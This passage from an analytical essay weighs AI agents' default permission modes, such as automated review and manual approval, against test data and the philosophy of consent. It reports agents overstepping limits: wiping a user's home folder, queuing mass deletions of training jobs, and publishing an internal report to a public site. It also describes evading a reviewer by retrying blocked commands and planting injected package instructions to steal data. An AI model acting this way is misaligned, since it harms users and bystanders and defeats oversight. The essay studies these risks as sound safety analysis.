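A third test tried the same attacks against several modes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in automated review. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review and 19.03% under Full Access.

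Auto-review thus cut successful attacks on the OpenAI model by more than two-thirds, which supports premise 2. But the choice of model mattered even more. With full access and no extra safeguards, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, far less often than attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Anthropic paid for the test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools. OpenAI also updated Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the gap between the products may have changed.

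Automated review performed much worse in an independent test. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, scope or level of risk vague. They compared Claude Code's decisions on 253 actions with the correct answers. The early version of automated review missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

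Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the other 160 actions, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult requests. They did not measure how people would have done on the same requests. Still, anyone who often gives an agent vague instructions for managing servers can expect less protection than the experiment with testers suggests.

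### People without software backgrounds

In August 2026, Ting Yan tested permission designs on 113 people who don't work in software (Yan 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

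One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they could let the assistant act, make it ask first, or forbid the action.

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those with manual approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

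Participants mostly used their rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked for permission to overreach, they approved 133 of 199 requests. Only 15 such actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked no necessary action, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

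The study doesn't reliably show whether manual approval stops more overreach than automated review. Participants blocked 59.6% of overreach under manual approval and 53.9% under automated review, but Yan doesn't test the difference. A rough calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% interval from 2.6 points in favour of automated review to 14.1 points in favour of manual approval. The true interval is probably wider, because each person made seven of the decisions.

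Even a reliable gap would be weak evidence about Claude Code's automated review, because people made all the decisions about overreach in both groups. Yan's model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants. The design is closer to Copilot's assisted permissions, which also refer doubtful actions to the user. When people made the final decision, they let 46% of the overreach through. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 necessary actions.

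The study is a better challenge to Anthropic's estimate of what people can catch. Participants with manual approval blocked about 60% of overreach, over four times the rate at which Claude Code's testers blocked dangerous commands. But the participants had only 18 decisions to make, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, while the testers had to notice one bad command among many technical prompts. How much manual approval protects people may depend heavily on how many prompts the developer shows and how it words them.

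Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake, though. Participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the assistant offered, and nearly all were happy for it to call the airport to confirm a flight. They also had no real money or messages at stake.

### What changing the default does to exposure

The following simple calculation is only an illustration of what these catch rates could mean for users as a group. It uses the June figure that 25% of Claude Code sessions started in full access, and assumes that the other 75% were in manual approval. It also assumes that dangerous commands are equally common and equally harmful in all sessions, and that full access stops none of them.

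With the testers' results, the share of dangerous commands that get through is:

before: (0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.864) = 0.90

If the sessions in manual approval all move to automated review, it becomes:

after: (0.25 × 1) + (0.75 × 0.110) = 0.33

The change cuts the total number of dangerous commands that get through by almost two-thirds without affecting users who chose full access. Those users' sessions then account for about three-quarters of the dangerous commands that remain. The developer's default would largely determine the risk for people who kept it.

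Some users would react to the new default by switching to full access. That would reduce the gain, but about 85% of the moved sessions would have to end up there to cancel it.

The gain could also disappear if the agent attempted more dangerous commands under automated review. Automated review lets through 116 commands for every 910 that people approve, so attempts in the moved sessions would have to rise to about 7.8 times their previous level to leave users no better off.

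Extra work alone seems unlikely to cause an increase that large. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise users who adopted automated review submit about 25% more sets of code changes. If dangerous attempts rose by the same proportion, the number that got through would still fall by a factor of more than six. But the adopters may have been more productive anyway, and one long unsupervised session may be riskier than several short ones.

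Retries could increase the number of attempts further, because the agent may try another version of a command after the classifier blocks it. If each version had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would get through is about 30% (1 − 0.89³). This example is pessimistic, because Anthropic and OpenAI both tell the agent to find a safer approach instead of working around a refusal. But a test that counts each command once will understate the danger from an agent that keeps retrying.

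The estimate depends even more on the catch rates. The table repeats the calculation with results from other tests. Those tests measured different things, so each row is a rough guide to how much the estimate could change, not a forecast.

| Assumption changed | Gets through before | Gets through after | Rise in attempts that cancels the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (testers' results) | 90% | 33% | 7.8-fold |
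| People tire and catch only 5% | 96% | 33% | 8.6-fold |
| Automated review misses 17%, as in Anthropic's March test | 90% | 38% | 5-fold |
| People catch 60%, as in Yan's study | 55% | 33% | 3.7-fold |
| Automated review misses 81%, as in the test by Ji and colleagues | 90% | 86% | 1.1-fold |

Automated review is safer in every row, but in the last row its advantage is so small that slightly more autonomy would erase it. The same default could therefore reduce risk a lot for programmers who give precise instructions but only slightly for those who give vague ones.

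Risk exposure also depends on the number of dangerous attempts and the harm from each, which the permission mode only partly controls. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions, so switching from Sol to Astra could lower the number of attempts without a change of mode. The harm from each attempt depends largely on what the agent can reach. For example, a user who never gives the agent the password to a live database can't lose that database to a bad command.

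"Largely fixes" is therefore too strong for the mode alone, but the developer also trains the models and sets how strict the reviewer is. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for fewer interruptions, and that trade-off applied to users who kept automated review.

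### One reviewer for everyone

The calculation so far covers only the average. A shared default also makes failures correlated, so many users are likely to suffer the same one at once. Anthropic lets users customise the classifier's instructions with their own trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions. But the instructions for interpreting a command and deciding whether the user authorised it are the same for everyone.

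Suppose that N users each face the same dangerous command, and each user's check has probability p of letting it through. The number of users harmed will average N × p under any arrangement, but its variance depends on ρ, the correlation between one user's outcome and another's:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If 1,000 people review the command independently, each with the testers' 86.4% chance of approving it, their outcomes are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). About 864 of them will be harmed, and the number will rarely be more than about 20 above or below that. If one automated reviewer makes the same decision for all 1,000, their outcomes are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). With an 11% miss rate, the average number harmed falls to 110, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

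On these figures, the worst case under automated review is only slightly worse than an ordinary case under manual approval. The larger difference is that under manual approval about 136 people refuse the command, and one of them might warn the others, whereas nobody sees a prompt when the shared reviewer misses something.

Attackers make correlation more serious because they don't have to choose commands at random. An attacker can subscribe to the product, try variations until one gets past the reviewer, and then plant it where many agents will find it. If that attack works every time, the 11% average understates the risk it poses.

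Willison described such an attack when Anthropic published its results. A software package could tell the agent to use a second package to download some "model files" before running the project's tests, and that second package would secretly steal data. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but he couldn't see how any version of it would prevent this attack, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

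Many reviewers share this weakness. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shall We Approve?* that a reviewer that sees only a command's text can't distinguish a build script that deletes temporary files from one that deletes the source code, if the same command runs both. The exemption for project edits that Ji and colleagues criticised is another common gap, since it applies to everyone who uses that mode.

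People share blind spots too. If a thousand programmers see the same uninformative prompt to run a setup script, nearly all of them will probably approve it. Their mistakes under manual approval are therefore less independent than the calculation assumes.

A shared classifier is also easier to improve, because one update can reach every user, whereas Anthropic has no comparable way to make people read their prompts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions for Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had seen and on others it had not. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but began missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

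Failures can also be correlated because users share the same model. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted several users' files in Codex. The model tried to change the home folder's location to a temporary folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. This could have happened to anyone using the model, but Sottiaux said it happened most often in full access, with no sandbox or Auto-review to stop the command.

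## Whether keeping a preset is consent

Premise 3, that keeping a preset is not consent to the risk, is true of some users and false of others. A user who knows about the setting, has a fair idea of what can go wrong under it and deliberately leaves it alone has consented to the risk, but a user with the same setting who doesn't know there is anything to decide has not. This also applies to cautious presets, because people who start in manual approval often run risks they know little about.

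### The conditions of consent

Most of the thinking about valid consent comes from medicine, where a doctor needs a patient's agreement to do things that would otherwise be an assault. MacKay's *Opt-out and consent* sets out the widely accepted account. The patient must be capable of deciding, must have received the relevant information and understood it well enough, and must decide voluntarily. The patient must also give consent, by a word, a gesture or sometimes a silence that they know will count as permission. Nearly all adult users of agents are capable of deciding, so whether keeping a preset is consent depends on the other four conditions: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and an act that gives permission.

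According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, people also consent to something under a particular description. A user may agree to "fewer interruptions" without agreeing to "a reviewer that misses some dangerous commands", even though both describe automated review.

Anthropic does fairly well on disclosure. Its documentation warns that automated review "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace the user's own review of sensitive operations. The August announcement also gave Anthropic's test results, including the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

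The law on medical consent has three standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what doctors usually disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. Agents are probably too new for developers' usual practice to be much of a guide. A reasonable user would want to know that the reviewer misses some dangerous commands and never sees most edits to project files. Users whose agents can reach a live customer database would want to know more, but the developer can't easily tell who they are.

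Disclosing risks does not guarantee that people understand them, and disclosing too much can make them harder to understand. Consent forms for medical trials can list so many serious risks that participants stop following them. Claude Code's page on permission modes could be criticized for the same reason, since it covers six modes, several cloud providers and dozens of version numbers.

### Silence as agreement

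A user who leaves a setting alone seems not to have performed any act that authorises. But silence can be such an act, as in the earlier example of a committee chair who asks for objections and hears none. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, uses a similar case, in which a chairman asks whether anyone objects to moving a board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. He wanted to know whether citizens agree to obey a government merely by living under it, and he set five conditions for treating silence as consent:

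1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. The person has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

Users can easily object to automated review, and the only consequence is that the prompts return. Simmons's example of an unfair procedure, by contrast, is a chairman who asks objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow. In Claude Code's terminal version, though, pressing Shift+Tab changes the mode only for the current session. The next session starts in automated review again unless the user has saved another mode or names one when launching the program.

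Employees are a harder case. If a company makes automated review the default for all its staff, an employee may worry that switching back will make them look slow. Simmons would probably count their silence as consent, because he thinks mere nervousness about speaking up to the chairman doesn't invalidate it. Medical ethicists are often stricter. If a doctor invites her own patient to join a study and he fears that his care will suffer if he refuses, many would treat his consent as involuntary even if the doctor had done nothing to cause the fear.

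The timing also fits Simmons's conditions poorly. Users who missed the August announcement learned of the change from a notice in a session that was already in automated review. They had no period for objecting beforehand and no deadline for objecting afterwards. They can switch at any time, which is more generous than a chairman's call for objections but leaves unclear when silence becomes agreement. The most plausible moment is when a user who has read the notice gives the agent a task.

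Even then, the user may not know that anyone is asking for agreement. The chairman ends with a question, while the notice reports a change and links to the documentation. A user could easily read it as product news, like a redesigned menu, and carry on working.

Simmons makes a similar objection to John Locke, who held that anyone who owned land in a country, or merely travelled on its roads, had tacitly consented to its government. Simmons argues that nobody can consent unintentionally, and a traveller may not intend to grant the government anything. A developer would make the same mistake as Locke by treating every task typed into an agent as agreement to its permission mode.

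*Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defines tacit consent more weakly, as the absence of active dissent. By that definition, nearly everyone who keeps automated review consents to it. But this includes people who have never heard of it, so their consent would not be evidence that they had accepted a risk.

### Three defences of opt-out organ donation

Defenders of opt-out organ donation have had to explain how a person who never filled in a form could have agreed to donate. They have offered at least three answers, and each has a counterpart for users who keep an AI agent's preset.

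Some rely on presumed consent, a guess about what the person wants or would have wanted, which will be wrong for some people. Saunders, in *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, imagines a country in which 20% of people would register as donors if they had to opt in, and 30% would refuse if they had to opt out. Neither rule reveals what the other 50% want. A developer who presumed that everyone wants automated review would also be wrong about some people. Some of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues wanted the agent to ask each time, although the alternative was blanket permission, not review by a second model.

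A developer also has less excuse for guessing than a surgeon does. The philosopher Michael Gill defends opt-out organ donation by arguing that nobody can ask a brain-dead patient, so the best policy is the one that makes the fewest mistakes about what patients wanted. MacKay answers that governments register people while they can still reply. He thinks respect for their autonomy requires asking them if asking isn't unreasonably burdensome, the decision is likely to come up, and people are likely to care about it. Similarly, he says, a surgeon who knows that a patient may need a blood transfusion during an operation should ask beforehand, in case the patient is a Jehovah's Witness.

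Agents seem to meet all three of MacKay's conditions. Asking a question at setup takes little effort, the agent may run its first command within a minute, and many users have strong feelings about permission prompts. Predicting what most users would say is therefore a poor substitute for asking them.

A different defence is that people who don't opt out have actually consented, so nobody needs to presume what they want. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, argues that silence is consent when the background conditions are right. Govert den Hartogh made a similar argument in *Tacitly consenting to donate one's organs* (2011). His main conditions are that people know what their silence means and that refusing is almost no burden to them.

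MacKay agrees that silence can be consent, but he thinks a clear announcement isn't enough, because each person has to understand what their silence will mean. He cites a survey in which only 28% of Europeans knew their country's rules on donation. In Austria, which has an opt-out rule, the figure was 19%. No comparable survey of agent users seems to exist. Agent users have an advantage over Austrians because the notice appears in the product while they are using it, but Anthropic's figures on settings don't show how many read it.

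Consent also differs from approval. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out donation and tacit consent*, responds to critics who want donation rules to track what people approve of, and doubts that consent requires approval. A board member can agree to a Tuesday meeting while privately disliking it. People can also approve of something without consenting to it. If a survey found that 90% of users were happy with automated review, that would be good evidence that Anthropic had chosen well, but it wouldn't show that those users had agreed to anything.

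The third defence doesn't require actual consent. In a 2010 article on normative consent, Saunders borrowed the philosopher David Estlund's idea that a refusal may carry no weight if it would be wrong to refuse. In one of Estlund's examples, a room-mate unreasonably never lets you play your radio, so you may sometimes play it anyway. Saunders argued that most people have a duty to donate their organs after death, because donation saves lives with little sacrifice on their part, and that doctors may therefore treat those who haven't objected as if they had agreed.

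This defence hardly applies to users' own risks, because nobody has a duty to let an agent change their files without asking. It is stronger when an agent handles other people's data. If automated review protects those people much better than manual approval does, a user may have a duty to accept it. That duty would be a reason to discount the user's refusal, but it wouldn't mean that the user had consented.

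### Steering by default

A user who could easily have refused a default may still object to how it works. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised this problem for nudges in general. Nudges take away nobody's freedom in a narrow sense, but Hausman and Welch see something paternalistic in policies that exploit people's "psychological foibles", even for those people's own benefit (quoted in Collins 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They argue that such policies "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*).

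How far the objection applies to a default depends on why people keep it. Someone who takes the preset as the developer's advice and decides to follow it is using her own judgement, if only briefly. If she keeps it because she never gets round to thinking about it, the default has bypassed her judgement. Den Hartogh discusses the related objection that opt-out donation is slightly manipulative because it exploits a common weakness in how people make decisions.

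Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who popularised nudges with Richard Thaler, replies that some default is unavoidable. A program has to start in some mode, and starting everyone in manual approval would steer them too. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, makes a similar point about organ donation. Someone has to do something with a dead body, so a rule against touching it without explicit consent is implausible.

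Sunstein's reply is a good answer to people who object to having any default, but it doesn't establish that users consent to the default they get. A hotel has to set the heating to some temperature before its guests arrive, but a guest who finds the room at 12 degrees hasn't agreed to that temperature.

The reply also doesn't cover steering that a developer could leave out. Claude Code would work without offering automated review inside its permission prompts, and Cursor could have left unticked the box that turned the approval of one command into a change of mode. Requiring everyone to make an active choice would also remove the default, though Saunders doubts that it would do much for understanding. He argues that it is no better than an opt-out rule if people know equally little under both.

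### Four users

Four invented users of Claude Code show how the conditions can come apart.

Nadia had never set a default. She typed a request and stepped away, and the notice, which appeared once at the top of the session, had scrolled out of sight by the time she came back. She resembles Peter, an imaginary Austrian in MacKay's article, who saw government advertisements about organ donation but didn't pay enough attention to realise that doing nothing made him a donor. Saunders had argued that such people still consent, just as ignorance of the law is no excuse. MacKay answers that the maxim determines whether Peter's doctors broke the law and has no bearing on whether Peter consented.

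Nadia may later notice that the prompts have stopped, and the status bar shows which mode she is in. But she could think they stopped because the agent is doing safer work. A newcomer who missed the notice would have even fewer clues, because they would never have seen the prompts.

Some philosophers think that consent can be valid if people had a fair opportunity to understand what they were agreeing to, even if they didn't take it. They were responding to cases in which research participants agreed to join a trial after misunderstanding the explanation. Nadia, however, never agreed to anything. Anthropic may have treated her fairly by showing the notice, and it would be harsh to blame the company because she missed it during a coffee break, but her silence still wasn't consent.

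Marcus had saved manual approval as his default, so Claude Code asked him once whether to switch to automated review. He accepted without reading the question because he wanted to get back to work. Saunders warns that people who have to choose may tick a box thoughtlessly, as they do with cookie banners and software licences, so active consent can be uninformed.

Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person doesn't understand everything the other side should disclose. On their view, Marcus may have validly agreed to automated review if he at least understood that he was changing how the agent gets approval. It is much harder to believe that he accepted the risk of a deleted database. If he thought he was dismissing an advertisement, he agreed to nothing by Simmons's standard, which requires consent to be intentional.

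Elena had no saved default either. She followed the link in the notice, read that automated review doesn't guarantee safety, tried both modes and left the preset alone. Her settings are the same as Nadia's, but she has consented. Saunders makes the same point about transplant workers, who can give informed consent by doing nothing because they know what an opt-out rule means. Elena's consent is also better than Marcus's, although he clicked on an answer and she didn't.

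She doesn't know how often the classifier will fail on her own work, and neither does Anthropic. Her consent can still be valid. Patients can validly agree to an experimental treatment whose side effects nobody has discovered yet, as long as the doctors don't conceal what they do know. But she agreed to the mode as the documentation described it when she read it. Anthropic has changed what automated review permits and can do so again. Her consent doesn't cover a looser version she has had no reasonable chance to hear about.

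Viktor distrusts automated review, so he saved manual approval in his settings. After a few hundred prompts, he began approving each one without reading it. He clearly consented to the mode, but he doesn't know what he is approving, even though explicit consent to every command looks like the strongest kind. The evidence on approval rates and on paid testers suggests that many people do the same.

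Viktor may also misunderstand what the prompts do for him. Medical researchers use the term "therapeutic misconception" for trial participants' belief that the procedures exist to treat them, when their purpose is to produce knowledge. Viktor similarly believes that the prompts protect him, but they can do so only if he reads them. Unlike Nadia, he can still refuse any single command before it runs, and that power would be valuable if he started reading the prompts again.

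A developer therefore can't secure consent just by choosing a cautious default. A Claude Code user who had never thought about permission modes hadn't agreed to the risks of manual approval, the old default, just as Nadia hadn't agreed to the risks of automated review. Any objection to the August change based on premise 3 applies equally to the old default.

### Trusting the developer and accepting the risk

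The best case for treating a kept preset as consent starts with the fact that Anthropic announced the change openly and users can reverse it with a single keystroke. Thaler and Sunstein have argued that an opt-out rule is compatible with patients' control over their own bodies when opting out is easy.

Users who keep the default may also be behaving sensibly. Most drivers are happy to let engineers decide how hard their anti-lock brakes should work. Anthropic's engineers know far more about the classifier than their customers do and, as staff told Willison, they use it on their own work. In medicine, a patient can ask her doctor to spare her the details and make the decision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as fairly consistent with her autonomy if she can take the decision back at any time. A default that users can change whenever they like looks much the same.

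But a patient who tells her doctor to decide knows that there is a decision to make. Elena could delegate the choice of mode to Anthropic, and so could a busier person who read only the notice and thought "fine, they know best". Nadia couldn't, because she didn't know there was a choice. An easy way to switch modes is also of little use to someone who doesn't know which mode she is in.

Like a doctor, whose training covers little of what else matters in a patient's life, Anthropic has expertise in only part of the decision. It knows more than its users about how often the classifier fails, but it doesn't know that a certain folder holds the only copy of somebody's thesis. Anthropic in effect concedes this when it recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, because only the user can say which changes are high-stakes.

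Doctors and developers can also have interests of their own. Robust consent is more necessary when a practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. A developer benefits when its agents do more work, and Anthropic promotes automated review partly because it lets Claude run for longer. The developer's choice of default may still be good for users, but they have more reason to want a say in it than drivers do in the design of their brakes.

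Even well-founded trust in a developer is different from accepting a risk. A user who trusts Anthropic's judgement believes that it has probably picked a sensible setting, whereas a user who accepts a risk agrees that a certain kind of loss may happen and gives up at least some of her complaint if it does. An airline passenger trusts the pilot to choose the route, but she hasn't agreed to fly through a thunderstorm. If the pilot carelessly flies through one, her trust strengthens her complaint, because she was relying on the pilot to keep her safe. A user who keeps a preset because "they must have thought about it" is in the passenger's position.

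A developer doesn't need consent as good as Elena's from every user. How much consent a doctor needs depends on how risky, private and controversial the procedure is. A nurse doesn't have to give a long explanation to each patient who holds out an arm for a blood test. Similarly, a notice is probably enough for someone using an agent on a hobby project with good backups, but it is a much weaker basis for letting an agent act freely on a company's payroll.

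Consent can also be the wrong protection. When researchers study anonymised medical records, the main danger is a data breach, and few patients can judge how secure the researchers' computers are. Legal and technical safeguards protect patients better than asking for their consent. Few agent users can judge how reliable a classifier is either, so reducing its failures may protect them better than asking them to accept those failures.

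### People who don't use the agent

Elena's consent covers only what is hers. Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. Elena can therefore let an agent into her own files, but she can't agree on behalf of a colleague whose work it deletes or a customer whose records it exposes.

Two incidents in Anthropic's August announcement, both stopped by the classifier, show how easily this could happen. In one, an agent working inside the company tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. In the other, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

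It's unclear from the announcement whose training jobs were at stake, but in a large company many would belong to people other than the agent's user. Colleagues may have accepted some risk from one another's tools by working on shared systems, but customers usually haven't, and most will never learn which permission mode a programmer was using. A customer whose records leak has the same complaint whether the programmer kept the preset, changed it or approved the command by hand.

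## How a default autonomy setting should be chosen

Somebody has to choose the mode an agent starts in, unless users are required to pick one. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) illustrates the problem with a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put something first. She could arrange the food to make her customers best off, arrange it at random, try to make them as fat as possible, or give them what she thinks they would choose on their own. The last option may be impossible to follow, even though it sounds the most respectful, because what customers choose depends partly on the order.

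The law rules out some default settings in some places but leaves developers plenty of choice. Lawyers, economists and software designers have suggested several rules for choosing well, and five of them lead to different results for the same product.

A hypothetical agent manages email and calendars for people who don't write software. Rosa, who runs a small lettings agency, has just installed it. The agent can search her messages, draft and send replies, add and move appointments, and delete things. Her mailbox holds tenants' bank details and references as well as newsletters.

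### What informed users would pick

One rule is to choose the setting that most users would pick if they understood it. Sunstein and Thaler call a decision inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited ability to think it through and no lack of willpower. Nobody has observed a user deciding under those conditions, so a developer has to estimate what users would choose from surveys or behaviour.

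In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what personal data it could share with various tools. For work email, participants chose "always share" in 27.7% of decisions, sharing once and being asked again in 53.6%, and "never share" in 10.4%. For work calendars, they chose "always share" more often (43.8%), nearly as often as sharing once (47.4%).

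By contrast, 58.9% of the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. They were thinking of programming assistants, which rarely need a mailbox, while the other participants had a task that involved one. A developer could therefore find a majority for or against mailbox access by changing the question.

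Behaviour is also hard to interpret. People in the data-sharing study often agreed to share data the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed it was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, even though every question carried a warning that the assistant might collect too much. A default based on those answers would repeat the mistake for everyone.

Predicting each user's preferences separately might be an improvement. In the same study, a model predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy from their earlier answers and those of similar people, but accuracy was only 66.9% without any earlier answers from the user. A default matters most on the first day, when the model would get about one decision in three wrong. Even when the model correctly predicts what Rosa will allow, she might decide differently if she understood the request.

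### Defaults that force disclosure

When a contract doesn't address some point, courts often fill the gap with what most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a court should sometimes instead choose a term that one party dislikes, so that this party has to speak up to escape it. They called this a penalty default.

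Their best-known example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. A miller who wants that protection must therefore tell the carrier what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

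The developer of Rosa's agent knows more than its users do about how often it makes mistakes. Under a penalty default, the agent would start out only drafting messages. If the developer wants users to let the agent send them, it has to explain why they should, ideally on a screen that gives the agent's error rate in tests.

A developer can respond to a draft-only default with advertising instead of information. Banks did this when the overdraft default changed, and many customers who opted in misunderstood the fees. The default would produce useful disclosure only if the developer had to show the figures before offering to turn on sending. A developer has little reason to penalise itself, so somebody else would probably have to impose the rule.

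However, Rosa knows things the developer doesn't, such as which landlord is about to sue her. A default can also encourage her to disclose this kind of information. For example, the agent could refuse to send anything to a contact until she has marked that person as routine. Marking twenty contacts would take her a few minutes, and the developer could never have worked out the list itself.

### Active choice

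The developer could also make Rosa choose a setting. The best evidence on active choice comes from a large American financial company that used it by accident. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its pension plan. It then moved to a telephone system, and employees who did nothing were not enrolled.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, compared employees who had to return a form saying whether they wanted to join a retirement savings plan with employees hired after that requirement ended. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher in the first group. The later group took about thirty months to reach a similar pattern of saving. Most people apparently had a preference but were slow to act on it.

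The researchers also built a model to work out when active choice is best. Each employee has an ideal savings rate, which the employer can't see, and loses more the further the default is from it. Changing the rate takes more effort on some days than on others, so waiting can be sensible. But people who give too much weight to the present wait too long.

If employees' ideal rates are similar and they don't delay much, the best default is in the middle of the range. If their ideal rates differ widely and they delay only moderately, a default towards one end can be better, because employees who are far from it will change it promptly, while those close to it can wait. If people delay badly, requiring an active choice is best even when their ideal rates differ only a little. A default can therefore be poor even if few people opt out, because many of those who stay may be losing out by delaying.

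Part of this model fits agents badly. An employee who leaves the default moves to her ideal savings rate, but a user who leaves manual approval may skip her ideal setting and choose full access, because that is the quickest way to stop the prompts. An uncomfortable default is much less attractive if it leads people to give agents more autonomy than they would ideally choose.

Carroll and colleagues also warn that active choice suits decisions that people understand better than the planner does. They think employees have a reasonable idea of how much to save but often choose investments badly, so an employer could make them choose a savings rate and still preset the fund. The same division would work for Rosa. She could choose during setup whether the agent may write to tenants without her, which she is able to decide, and the developer could set how strict the reviewing model is. In related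 experiments, preselecting some or all of the pension choices raised enrolment by 10 to 25 points, partly because employees had less to decide.

A reminder is a poor substitute for a required choice. At another company, researchers mailed a survey about saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined the pension plan. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered enrolled, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't. If agent users behave the same way, few will change their settings in response to a notice that merely mentions other modes.

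Making people choose has its own drawbacks. Rosa may pick "ask me", as most of Yan's participants did when they wrote rules, and face the same decision later when she is busy. She may also prefer not to choose. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, argues that overriding this preference is paternalistic. He suggests "simplified active choosing", in which people can choose or fall back on a default. That seems fair to Rosa, but the developer still needs a good default for everyone who doesn't choose.

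### Least access

Computer security has a stricter principle, called fail-safe defaults, which dates from the 1960s. A system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. The main argument for this principle is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If Rosa forgets to add a tenant to the list of people the agent may write to, the agent won't send the message and she will soon find out. If the agent can instead write to anyone who isn't on a forbidden list, and she forgets to add her ex-husband, the agent could message him without her knowing until he replies.

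Under this rule, the agent would start with no access to her mail or calendar. It would request calendar access when she first asked about an appointment, and permission to send mail when she first wanted a message sent. Many people seem comfortable granting limited permissions like these. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing to agree when the access had clear limits.

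Read-only access to a mailbox is riskier than it sounds, because messages contain password-reset links and other people's secrets, and a hostile email can include instructions for the agent. But most of the danger comes from letting an agent both read private messages and send its own. Either permission alone is fairly safe, so a developer that considers them separately will underestimate the risk of granting both.

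Strict defaults also push people towards full access, as the Claude Code figures showed. If Rosa has to grant access one folder at a time and each request has an "allow everything" button, she will probably press it within days. The rule works better if each grant covers a whole job and expires when the job is done. It should also account for the harm that withholding permission can cause, since an agent without permission to send might miss the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit.

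### Defaults that vary with the stakes

The rules so far have mostly treated the agent's autonomy as one setting, or a few. A developer could instead preset a different level of autonomy for each kind of action, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the user could undo it. In their survey of developers, Wu and colleagues recommend a version of this, in which the agent takes low-risk actions on its own, needs approval for risky ones, and never takes certain others.

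A rough calculation can show where to draw the line. Stopping to ask is worthwhile when

q × r × h > c

Here q is the chance that the proposed action is a mistake, r is the chance that the user catches the mistake if asked, h is the harm if the mistake goes through, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose a prompt takes Rosa six seconds and her time is worth $60 an hour, so c is 10 cents. The other figures are also invented, except for the starting value of r, 60%, which is about the share of overreach that Yan's participants blocked under manual approval.

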